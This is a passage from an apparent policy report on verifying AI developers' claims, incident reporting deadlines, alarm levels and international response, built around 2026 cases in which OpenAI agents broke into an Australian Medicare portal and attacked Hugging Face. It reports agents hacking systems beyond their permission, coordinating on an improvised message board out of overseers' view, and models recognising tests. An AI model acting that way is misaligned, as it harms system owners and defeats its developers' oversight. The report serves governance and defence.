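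If the evaluators get 25%, the developer's claim is wrong. If they also get 8%, the claim is more credible but not proven, because a better harness might produce a higher score. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English-language cases in which agents seemed aware that their surroundings were simulated. A test before release also can't detect later changes. Evaluators placed inside the company would be more likely to notice them.

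Software can help check whether the model on sale is the one that the evaluators tested. A developer can compute a short code from the model's file, called a fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints show that two files are identical, but not that customers are using the tested file. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a more ambitious method called confidential computing. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test, and both inspect the program that will run them together on protected hardware. Each side learns the result without seeing what the other supplied. The protection may not withstand attacks by a powerful state, so it suits commercial secrets better than military ones.

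The claim about a secret model is the hardest to check. Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so tamper-resistant power meters and monitors of the traffic between chips could reveal a large undeclared training run, though not what the chips were calculating. A developer might also rent computers in a country without monitoring. One remedy would be to have developers notify an authority before a large run, and computing companies check the notice before giving them access.

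Chips that can report on their own use would provide better evidence, but experts disagree about whether they are practical. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic estimate is that production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic is that it is impossible. Inspectors also cannot confirm that a model is safe by examining its internal workings, because current methods for interpreting models are not reliable enough.

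Whistleblowers can reveal things that nobody outside the company would think to look for, such as a hidden model or a failed test that managers ignored. A whistleblower may be mistaken or know only part of the story, so a report should be investigated before it is treated as proof. An international body could offer a secure channel and follow up on reports, but only the host states can stop an American company from suing its employee or protect a Chinese engineer from prosecution.

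A new body should begin with audits and outside testing, which evaluators can do now, while funding hardware research. It should publish how it checked each claim, because support from a company's records is much weaker evidence than the same result from the body's own evaluators.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

People who want strong verification often point to the IAEA's nuclear inspections. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and IAEA inspectors then measure the material, install seals and cameras, and take samples. The inspectors know roughly how much material matters, since the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

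AI chips have some of the features that make it possible to check compliance. Inspectors can count them, and large data centres are hard to hide. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare its sales with the chips that data centres declare.

The comparison is much weaker for the models themselves. When someone steals plutonium, the stock shrinks, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. There is also no equivalent of the eight kilograms, because the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model, and developers need fewer of them each year to reach the same ability. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but a developer can change a model's behaviour in days. Close inspection could also expose the secrets that a company or government most wants to protect.

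A treaty requiring inspections of AI developers in the United States and China would also face a political objection, because it would impose more on both countries than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. That treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, including these two, and does not oblige them to accept inspections, although they have opened some civilian sites voluntarily.

The IAEA's record is mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the programme's full extent emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can discover a violation, but they depend on other states to act on it.

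For chips and large training runs, an AI body could sensibly copy the nuclear system's combination of declarations and checks. For models, civil aviation is a more practical precedent. The UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities, not airlines. An AI body could likewise examine how the American institute tests American models and review a sample of its results, without handling the models itself. Host states would find this easier to accept. A government determined to protect its companies could still mislead the auditors, so the body should ask for a second country's institute to repeat some of the tests.

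## Incident reports and the exchange of test results

An information exchange is meant to supply test results and incident reports. An institute that repeats another country's tests needs to see the original results, and auditors cannot investigate an accident that a developer has kept secret. The designers of the exchange have to decide what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom, how fast and in what form, who may read the reports, and who analyses them. A breach in Australia in 2026 raised nearly all of these questions.

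### The Medicare breach, day by day

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent in an internal test was looking for figures on medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails released to parliament, reports that the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

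Australian government systems did not detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company then spent four weeks on what it called "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach on 18 June (19 June in Australia).

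OpenAI emailed the notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

OpenAI is known to have documented the breach 55 days into the 84-day delay, so a reporting deadline could have shortened only the last 29 days. To shorten the first 55, a mandate should also require developers to log what their agents do on other people's systems and to check those logs on a schedule, perhaps every month.

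### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident by the harm it causes, whether to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The Medicare breach does not fit the definition of an incident well. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "minor" in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Other governments would still want to know that an agent had broken into a government server that nobody had asked it to attack.

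A better definition would cover any event in which an AI system causes serious harm, enters a computer system without permission or evades its developer's monitoring. A near miss would then be an event that only a safeguard or luck kept from meeting that definition. If the portal had blocked the agent's last attempt, the Medicare case would have been a near miss, and the report would have been almost as useful.

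The definition must also cover models that are not yet released. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Paula Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) called for monitoring and reporting of incidents "that arise after deployment". That wording would exclude the Medicare breach and the July attack on Hugging Face, because both began in internal tests.

A broad definition of an incident can produce too many reports. If one run in a million involved a small breach of the rules, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, most of them trivial. Developers could report individually only the events in which an agent got outside the company's systems or deceived its monitors, and send a quarterly count of the rest.

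New York's legislators dropped a broad definition of an incident. The first version of their RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", provided the event was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Medicare breach might have qualified. The replacement definition is much closer to California's narrower one.

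### Deadlines and the events that start them

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets the main reporting duty for frontier developers. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to select staff. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 that does not cover Article 55, so frontier developers have to look to the code of practice for specific deadlines.

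The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a reasonable suspicion about the model's role is enough to require a report, and that the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

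Under California's SB 53, the period for reporting an incident begins when the developer discovers it. New York's begins later, going by the wording of a memo by Governor Kathy Hochul. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo as giving developers 72 hours from having "made or reached the determination" that an incident has occurred.

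| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main triggers | Clock starts | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Serious incidents | No set point | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Applies to signatories | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | Developer becomes aware | 2 to 15 days, by severity | EU AI Office |
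| California, SB 53 | In force | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State emergency office; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to California's | Developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | State of New York |

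### The Medicare breach under each rule

The next table uses 12 August as the day OpenAI became aware and, for comparison, applies New York's law as if it had already been in force.

| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Clock starts | Report due | Compared with 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Arguably | No set point | No fixed date | Cannot be calculated |
| EU code of practice | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 12 August | 17 August | 24 days earlier |
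| California, SB 53 | Probably not | 12 August | 27 August | 14 days earlier |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not | 12 August or later | 15 August or later | Up to 26 days earlier |

OpenAI has signed the EU code, but it could have argued that the breach was not serious, or that an internal agent's behaviour in Australia was outside the EU's remit. California's law is harder to apply. Nobody was hurt, so the triggers that require death or injury are ruled out. That leaves the deception trigger, which, according to the definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a model to deceive its own developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The Medicare agent got round the portal's defences, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. Even for the far larger Hugging Face attack, the Institute for Law & AI found it unclear whether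 the agents' conduct met every element of that trigger.

Any deadline that starts with the developer's own conclusion rewards a slow investigation, so New York's 72 hours can end later than California's 15 days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI says it was still investigating after 12 August. If it had reached its formal determination on 9 September, an email the next day would have met New York's deadline. California's deadline, if the law had covered the breach, would have passed two weeks before that email.

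An international body should therefore count the reporting deadline from when a developer reasonably suspects an incident, as the EU code does, and accept a first report that is short and possibly wrong. Three days would be enough for a paragraph on what happened, which systems it affected and what the developer has done so far, with the full account to follow later.

### Who should receive the report

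Even prompt reports under these laws might never have reached the Australian government. The reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets California's officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. Under the EU code, reports go to the AI Office, which has no duty to warn Australia. Even without power over developers, an international body could help by passing reports from the countries that receive them to the countries that need them.

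The developer should tell the owner of the affected system first, and directly. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a known flaw and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Those figures are a minister's summary, and the actual time surely varies a lot between flaws. But if they are even roughly right, a 15-day deadline is too long to help whoever has to fix the server.

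After warning the owner, the developer would report to an authority in its host state, which would have a day or two to forward the report to the international body. The body would then alert a contact point in each country concerned. These contact points would be reachable at all hours, like those under the International Health Regulations. The body should also accept reports from victims, employees and independent researchers, in case a host state withholds damaging information about its own company. California already takes reports from the public, and the EU code requires signatories to give users and third parties a way to report.

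Only host states can compel their developers to take part. Developers with no legal duty to report incidents now choose whether to tell anyone, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in Australia's parliament in October. Both also said they would welcome a duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. An international body could use voluntary agreements to hold them to that until reporting is required by law.

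### A common form

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Anyone who uses the form must complete seven of its 29 items, which include what happened, who was harmed and what kind of AI system was involved. The framework suits hiring tools and self-driving cars as well as frontier models, so a new body would want to add questions about agents, such as which tools the agent had, which safeguards were off and how the developer learned of the incident.

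The framework is voluntary. The European Commission aims to align its draft guidance for high-risk systems with it wherever possible, but none of the rules in the tables requires developers to fill it in. In February 2026 the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to build for frontier AI. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he suggested the framework could evolve into an international response centre.

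That would go well beyond the OECD's present work. Its incident monitor relies on press reports, so it could not have picked up the Medicare breach until Albanese announced it, two weeks after OpenAI's email. A new body should still adopt the OECD's reporting form, with a short supplement for agents, because the form is good enough and a new one would give developers another set of categories to reconcile.

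### Who may see dangerous test results

Test results are harder to share than incident reports because they can reveal what a model could do before anyone has misused it. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) listed what institutes can exchange at little risk, including testing software, incident definitions and decisions about which models to test. They warned that companies may refuse voluntary testing if they expect the results to be shared widely, and that some results, such as how well a model helps with cyberattacks, affect national security. They thought institutes might also want to withhold techniques for revealing everything a model can do.

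Institutes can avoid much of this difficulty by splitting each result into parts. The table shows how four levels of confidentiality might work when an institute finds that a model can write a working attack on hospital software.

| Level | Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The general method, and whether the model crossed the agreed threshold |
| Member | All member governments | The model's name, the kind of software at risk and the precautions to take |
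| Vetted | Institutes with secure systems and cleared staff | Exact scores, test conditions and records of the test without the attack code |
| Restricted | The testers, the developer, the host state and the maker of the software | The attack code and the prompts that produced it |

A hospital in a country without an AI safety institute needs to know which software to update, and it can make the update without seeing the attack. Intelligence agencies have long written reports this way, with a section for wide circulation that does not reveal the secret source. However, most governments would have to act on a warning without seeing the evidence, which is another reason to have a second country's institute repeat the test.

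The strongest security objection is that the body's own collection of working attacks on hospitals, banks and power stations would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. The body should therefore keep only a record that the restricted material exists and who has it, not the material itself. For the vetted level, Adan and colleagues suggested secure protocols and eventually a clearing house. They also thought that methods for testing national security risks might be best kept among countries that already share intelligence.

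Secrecy can also be misused, because officials can always find a reason to restrict an embarrassing result. The mandate could provide that material drops one level after six months unless the institute holding it explains in writing why it should not. Once hospitals have installed the software maker's fix, most of the reasons for secrecy are gone. Developers should see their results before wider release so they can correct errors, but they should not be able to block the release.

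### Penalties and candour

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system for reporting near misses in aviation. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports within 10 days can usually escape a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

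An AI body could copy aviation's limits on punishment more easily than its anonymity. American aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, but frontier AI has only a few developers, and anyone in the industry could guess whose agent had got into a government portal. A developer therefore needs a promise about how officials will use its report. The Australian government's review of the Medicare breach recommended exploring such protections, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission takes the weaker position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

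There is a good case for harsher treatment. New York's fines start at a maximum of $1 million, which a large developer would hardly notice. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh said these companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and he wants the people in charge to face criminal liability. The Australian government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include exploring an offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent a model's harmful conduct and considering mandatory reporting with a deadline. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported that a new regulator will follow.

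Walsh is right that small fines will not change much, but heavy penalties for whatever a company discovers would give it a reason not to look. This risk is greater than in aviation, where a pilot usually knows she has nearly hit another aircraft. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its own records. Penalties should therefore fall on developers that fail to keep logs, fail to check them or conceal what they find. A developer that searches and reports on time should get some protection, as long as it did not act recklessly and its victims can still sue.

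### Signs that the system is failing

A low number of reports can mean that AI systems are causing few incidents or that companies are not reporting them. The body can tell which by counting the incidents that victims, journalists or employees revealed first. If developers had left half of those unreported, the system is not working. It should also receive many more reports of near misses than of serious incidents, as aviation does.

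California will provide an early test of incident reporting on 1 January 2027, when its emergency office is due to send the legislature its first summary of reported incidents, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. California's reporting triggers are narrow, so an almost empty summary would offer little reassurance.

Incompatible categories become apparent when officials try to add reports together. Even within California, the law defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. Under SB 53's rules for developers, the theft of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. *Labor Code section 1107*, which protects whistleblowers, also counts theft that results in damage to property. An employee could therefore report a critical safety incident that her employer has no duty to report. An international body should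 require each member to show how its legal categories correspond to the common form, and should treat a large share of reports marked "other" as a sign that the form needs revision.

Failing to analyse reports is the easiest failure to overlook, because the number of reports received can still look healthy. A yearly summary like California's comes too late to warn anyone about a flaw that an agent is exploiting now. The body needs analysts who read every report within a day and look for the same behaviour in different companies' models. It should publish how soon its analysts read new reports and how many reports lead to a warning, a repair or a new test.

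## Detecting threats, raising an alarm and coordinating the response

An analyst who reads every incident report within a day will sometimes find one that calls for immediate action. Threat management covers the seven steps that follow. The table shows who could act at each step today and what an international body could add.

| Step | Who could act today | What an international body could add |
|---|---|---|
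| Detect: notice that something is wrong | Developers, victims, independent researchers | Compare reports from different countries and companies |
| Assess: work out the cause, the severity and how far it could spread | Developers, victims' security staff, national institutes | Experts on call from several institutes |
| Alert: warn those at risk | Developers, victims, national cyber agencies | One official who can warn every country at once |
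| Convene: bring together the people who must decide | Host states, the UN Security Council | A list of contacts and a meeting within hours |
| Contain: stop the system and limit the damage | Developers, cloud companies, owners of the computers under attack | Agreed shutdown procedures and tools for responders |
| Recover: restore what the system damaged | Owners and computer emergency teams | Specialists on loan to countries that have none |
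| Review: find out why it happened | Developers and the reviewers they hire | An inquiry that chooses its own scope |

In practice the steps overlap, because responders start to contain an attack before they fully understand it. Alerting and convening are the weakest steps across borders. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an overview that predates the UN Panel, listed no initiative covering emergency response. The planned US–China channel is the main addition since then.

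### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI, whose agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, gives the fullest account of it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to the company, the attack began during hacking tests with fewer safeguards than its public models have. METR later found that about 700 agents took part and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

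| Date in 2026 | Event | Step | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | Detect | That team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents crash an internal service | Assess | Security leaders, who did not understand the message board's importance |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Detect | Hugging Face, within days |
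| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Alert, recover | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | Detect, contain | OpenAI, about the attack on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack | Assess | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | Alert | Everyone |
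| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | Review | Everyone, in detail |

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents about six weeks before they reached Hugging Face. But the people who handled the crash in July did not understand what their colleagues had seen in May. They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents had built a new board by 8 July. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitors since July using what it learned from this attack, which gave the monitors an advantage in the retrospective test.

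Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but did not know who was behind it, while OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not know they had attacked Hugging Face. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

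An international body could have helped most during those four days. On 16 July it could have asked every frontier developer to search its records for contact with Hugging Face over the previous week. There are few enough developers to call each one by telephone. A quick answer would also have helped OpenAI, because the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. But the request would have worked only if OpenAI had searched its records, which is uncertain because the news from Hugging Face had not led it to the answer.

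Governments may have known little more than the public. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, but did not name them. A week later, The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had told the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity, and the FBI declined to comment. The Institute for Law & AI notes that US state reporting laws require very little information even when they apply. The OECD's public monitor has an entry for the case, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but it is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI went public about the incident.

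### What should set off an alarm

The possible triggers for an alarm are harm, a near miss, and a model crossing a capability threshold in tests. Harm is the easiest to agree on, but an alarm that waits for it comes after someone has been harmed. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts had different expectations of the planned channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the US and Chinese governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger was an agent getting into websites or other online resources without permission. The Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's criterion on 11 July, but probably never Chan's.

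An alarm triggered by near misses could have gone off in late May, when OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. Capability thresholds can give even earlier warning, because a developer can test a model before anyone uses it. But crossing a threshold shows only what the model can do, and several developers may cross the same one within a few months. If each crossing set off a public alarm, people would soon stop paying attention.

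A body could therefore use different levels of alarm for different triggers. The table gives one possible design.

| Level | Trigger | Who declares it | Who hears it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A near miss or a crossed threshold, or an attack of unknown origin | The duty officer | Developers and national contact points, in confidence | Developers search their records and give a first answer within six hours |
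| Warning | An incident that could spread to other countries | The head of the alert unit | All member governments and the companies at risk | Governments pass it on; the developer sends daily updates |
| Emergency | Serious harm in several countries, or a system that its developer cannot stop | The head of the body | The public | The developer pauses the system if it can; governments meet within 24 hours |

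A notice would also prompt developers to look for the same behaviour in their own models. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a notice had gone out when the first of these cases became known, the other companies could have checked their records sooner.

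States have twice refused to give the WHO an intermediate level of alert, so this design would meet resistance. The resistance may be weaker for AI, because any public health alert can lead other countries to restrict travel and trade, whereas a confidential notice to a few developers gives foreign governments little reason to punish anyone.

As at the WHO, one named official should have the power to declare an emergency, after consulting the developer's host state but without needing its permission. The developer knows the most about its system but has the most to lose from publicity, and the host state may want to protect it. To prevent misuse of this power, the official should publish the reasons within a day, and the emergency should end after a week unless outside experts advise renewing it.

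An alarm can impose only the duties that states have already accepted, and without such duties, declaring an emergency amounts to a public request. OpenAI now has a stricter rule for its own staff, who are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The body could similarly raise a notice to a warning if the developer does not answer in time. It should not apply this rule to emergencies, because a mistaken emergency would harm people all over the world, while pausing a test mostly affects the company running it.

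### The costs of false and late alarms

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose an alert desk receives ten worrying reports a year. One is the start of a real attack and nine are harmless, but the desk needs a day to tell whether a report is real. Warning every government costs $20 million each time, mostly in staff hours and interrupted work. If the warning about the real attack comes a day late, the attack does another $500 million of damage, spread evenly over the day. The desk could instead begin with a confidential notice to developers, which costs $1 million and lets it find out in six hours whether the report is real.

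| Policy | Cost of checks and false warnings | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a day for confirmation | $0 | $500 million | $500 million |
| Warn every government at once | $180 million | $0 | $180 million |
| Send a notice, then warn if the attack is real | $10 million | $125 million | $135 million |

The table leaves out the $20 million for the warning about the real attack, since all three policies include it. Waiting is by far the most expensive policy, even though nine of the ten reports are harmless. If the desk must choose between warning at once and waiting a day, it should warn whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 4%, the point at which the expected costs of the two mistakes are equal. But if the alarm stopped work on every frontier model and cost $5 billion, the desk would need to be about 91% sure, so each level of alarm needs its own standard of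 evidence.

Sending a notice first is cheapest here only because the damage builds up evenly. If the attack did more than $170 million of damage in its first six hours, warning everyone at once would be cheaper. That could easily happen with AI agents, which gained control of several groups of servers at Hugging Face in under 13 hours, according to Willison. When an attack is clearly under way, the duty officer should be able to skip the notice.

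False alarms also make people slower to respond. After nine of them, a hospital's security staff might leave the tenth warning until morning. If half the recipients did that, a warning about a real attack might prevent only $250 million of damage instead of $500 million. The body should publish how many of its warnings were false and how many real attacks it missed, because an alert desk that never raises a false alarm is probably waiting too long to warn people.

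### Convening governments

After an alert, somebody has to bring the right people together, including the developer's security chief, officials from the host state and the countries under attack, and the cloud companies whose computers the agents are using. An international body could keep their phone numbers up to date and test them every month. This simple step could help prevent delays like the one after the Medicare breach, when OpenAI's notice sat unread for about 36 hours.

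The Security Council can meet quickly because its president must call a meeting when any member asks for one. France held the presidency in September 2026 and arranged the Council's meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, which its foreign minister chaired. It took place nine weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as a ministerial briefing that covered the possible loss of human control. It says the United States and China took opposite positions.

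In September 2014 the Council called a non-military emergency, the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, a threat to international peace and security, but it did so nearly six weeks after the WHO had declared an emergency. A delay that long would be much too slow for stopping an AI agent. The Council would be more useful if one government believed that another had attacked it on purpose, or if a government refused to make a company shut down a dangerous system. Even then, the United States or China could veto a resolution about its own companies. The AI safety body would give the Council an agreed account of the facts, so that ministers did not have to rely on rival intelligence reports.

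### Containing the damage and recovering

Only people who control the computers an agent runs on can stop it, and they will not include international officials. In July, OpenAI stopped its own tests and locked away the model that had driven the attack. If an agent runs on an openly released model, no company can shut down every copy, so cloud companies and national agencies would have to find the copies one at a time, perhaps in dozens of countries. An international body could help by agreeing with cloud companies in advance on what evidence they need to cut off a customer.

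Defenders also need tools. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. A smaller victim might not have had the computers or staff to do that.

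The body could keep a register of trusted emergency teams, and developers could agree to give those teams models with fewer restrictions during an attack. Criminals would try to get onto the register. Developers could reduce the risk by admitting only established teams, recording how they use the models and ending their access when the incident is over.

Recovery falls mainly to computer emergency teams, which help organisations to repair and protect their systems. Carnegie Mellon University started the first one in 1988, after a self-copying program known as the Morris worm disrupted thousands of computers. The UN envoy cited World Bank figures of 500 such teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, but these are hard to interpret. The 500 cannot all be national teams, because the World Bank classes fewer than 90 economies as high-income, and they probably include the teams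 of companies and universities. The low-income figure is more useful, because there are about 25 low-income countries, so at least 19 have no team if the count is complete. A drafter should ask the World Bank how it defined a team and when it made the count before using these numbers in a budget.

A country without a team is likely to find an intrusion late. In the short run, the body could lend it two or three specialists, as the WHO does in outbreaks. Even countries with good teams may need some help reading an agent's records to find out what it was trying to do, which, unlike restoring a server, is not ordinary security work.

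### Who should review an incident

OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack was unusually open. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were assessing the agents' behaviour. Four weeks later the two organisations published 91 pages, and OpenAI published 37 of its own. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warning signs in May, the crash on 4 July and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's internal systems. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of why it missed the early signs, which is the information that would most help other developers.

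Civil aviation has a better arrangement for investigating accidents. Under the UN aviation agency's rules, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the plane was built, registered and operated can each send a representative. The investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days, and their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. An AI body could use similar rules, with the victim's country and the host state both taking part. The investigators should choose which dates and records to examine, although a developer could ask them to keep trade secrets out of the published report.

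The timing also affects what governments will agree to. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, the body should draft proposals beforehand and publish a first review while ministers are still paying attention. Rules written in a crisis may be bad, however, so any emergency power should have an expiry date.

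### The channel between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out chip export controls, and China did not answer immediately, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI communication channel when they met in Washington later that week, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

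The channel had made little visible progress by late November. On 10 November, Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but neither government announced that the channel was open.

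Bessent announced from Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

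Neither government can count on having anything to report, so a working telephone line between them would not be enough. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House accord that developers signed in September does not require them to notify regulators either. China's government has more authority over its companies but divides AI oversight among several ministries and agencies. Unless both countries fix these problems, American officials might have only public information to send their Chinese counterparts.

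The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If hundreds of AI agents from an American company accidentally broke into Chinese power stations, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether it was an attack by the US government. A prompt explanation with technical details that Chinese engineers could check might persuade them that it was an accident. Without such details, they could not distinguish the message from one a guilty government would send. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff, and that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

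### A centre, a network or a bilateral line

A standing response centre would have staff on duty at all hours and the authority to issue alerts. At a discussion in New Delhi, the OECD's secretary-general suggested that the organisation's incident reporting framework could grow into such a centre, but Digital Watch recorded that the discussion left its legal authority and governance unresolved. Idle time between emergencies would not be a serious problem for a small centre, because keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten full-time staff on a 35-hour week, before holidays, and they could read incident reports in quiet hours. The lack of authority matters more, since a centre that developers and host states can ignore would have to learn of most incidents from the victims.

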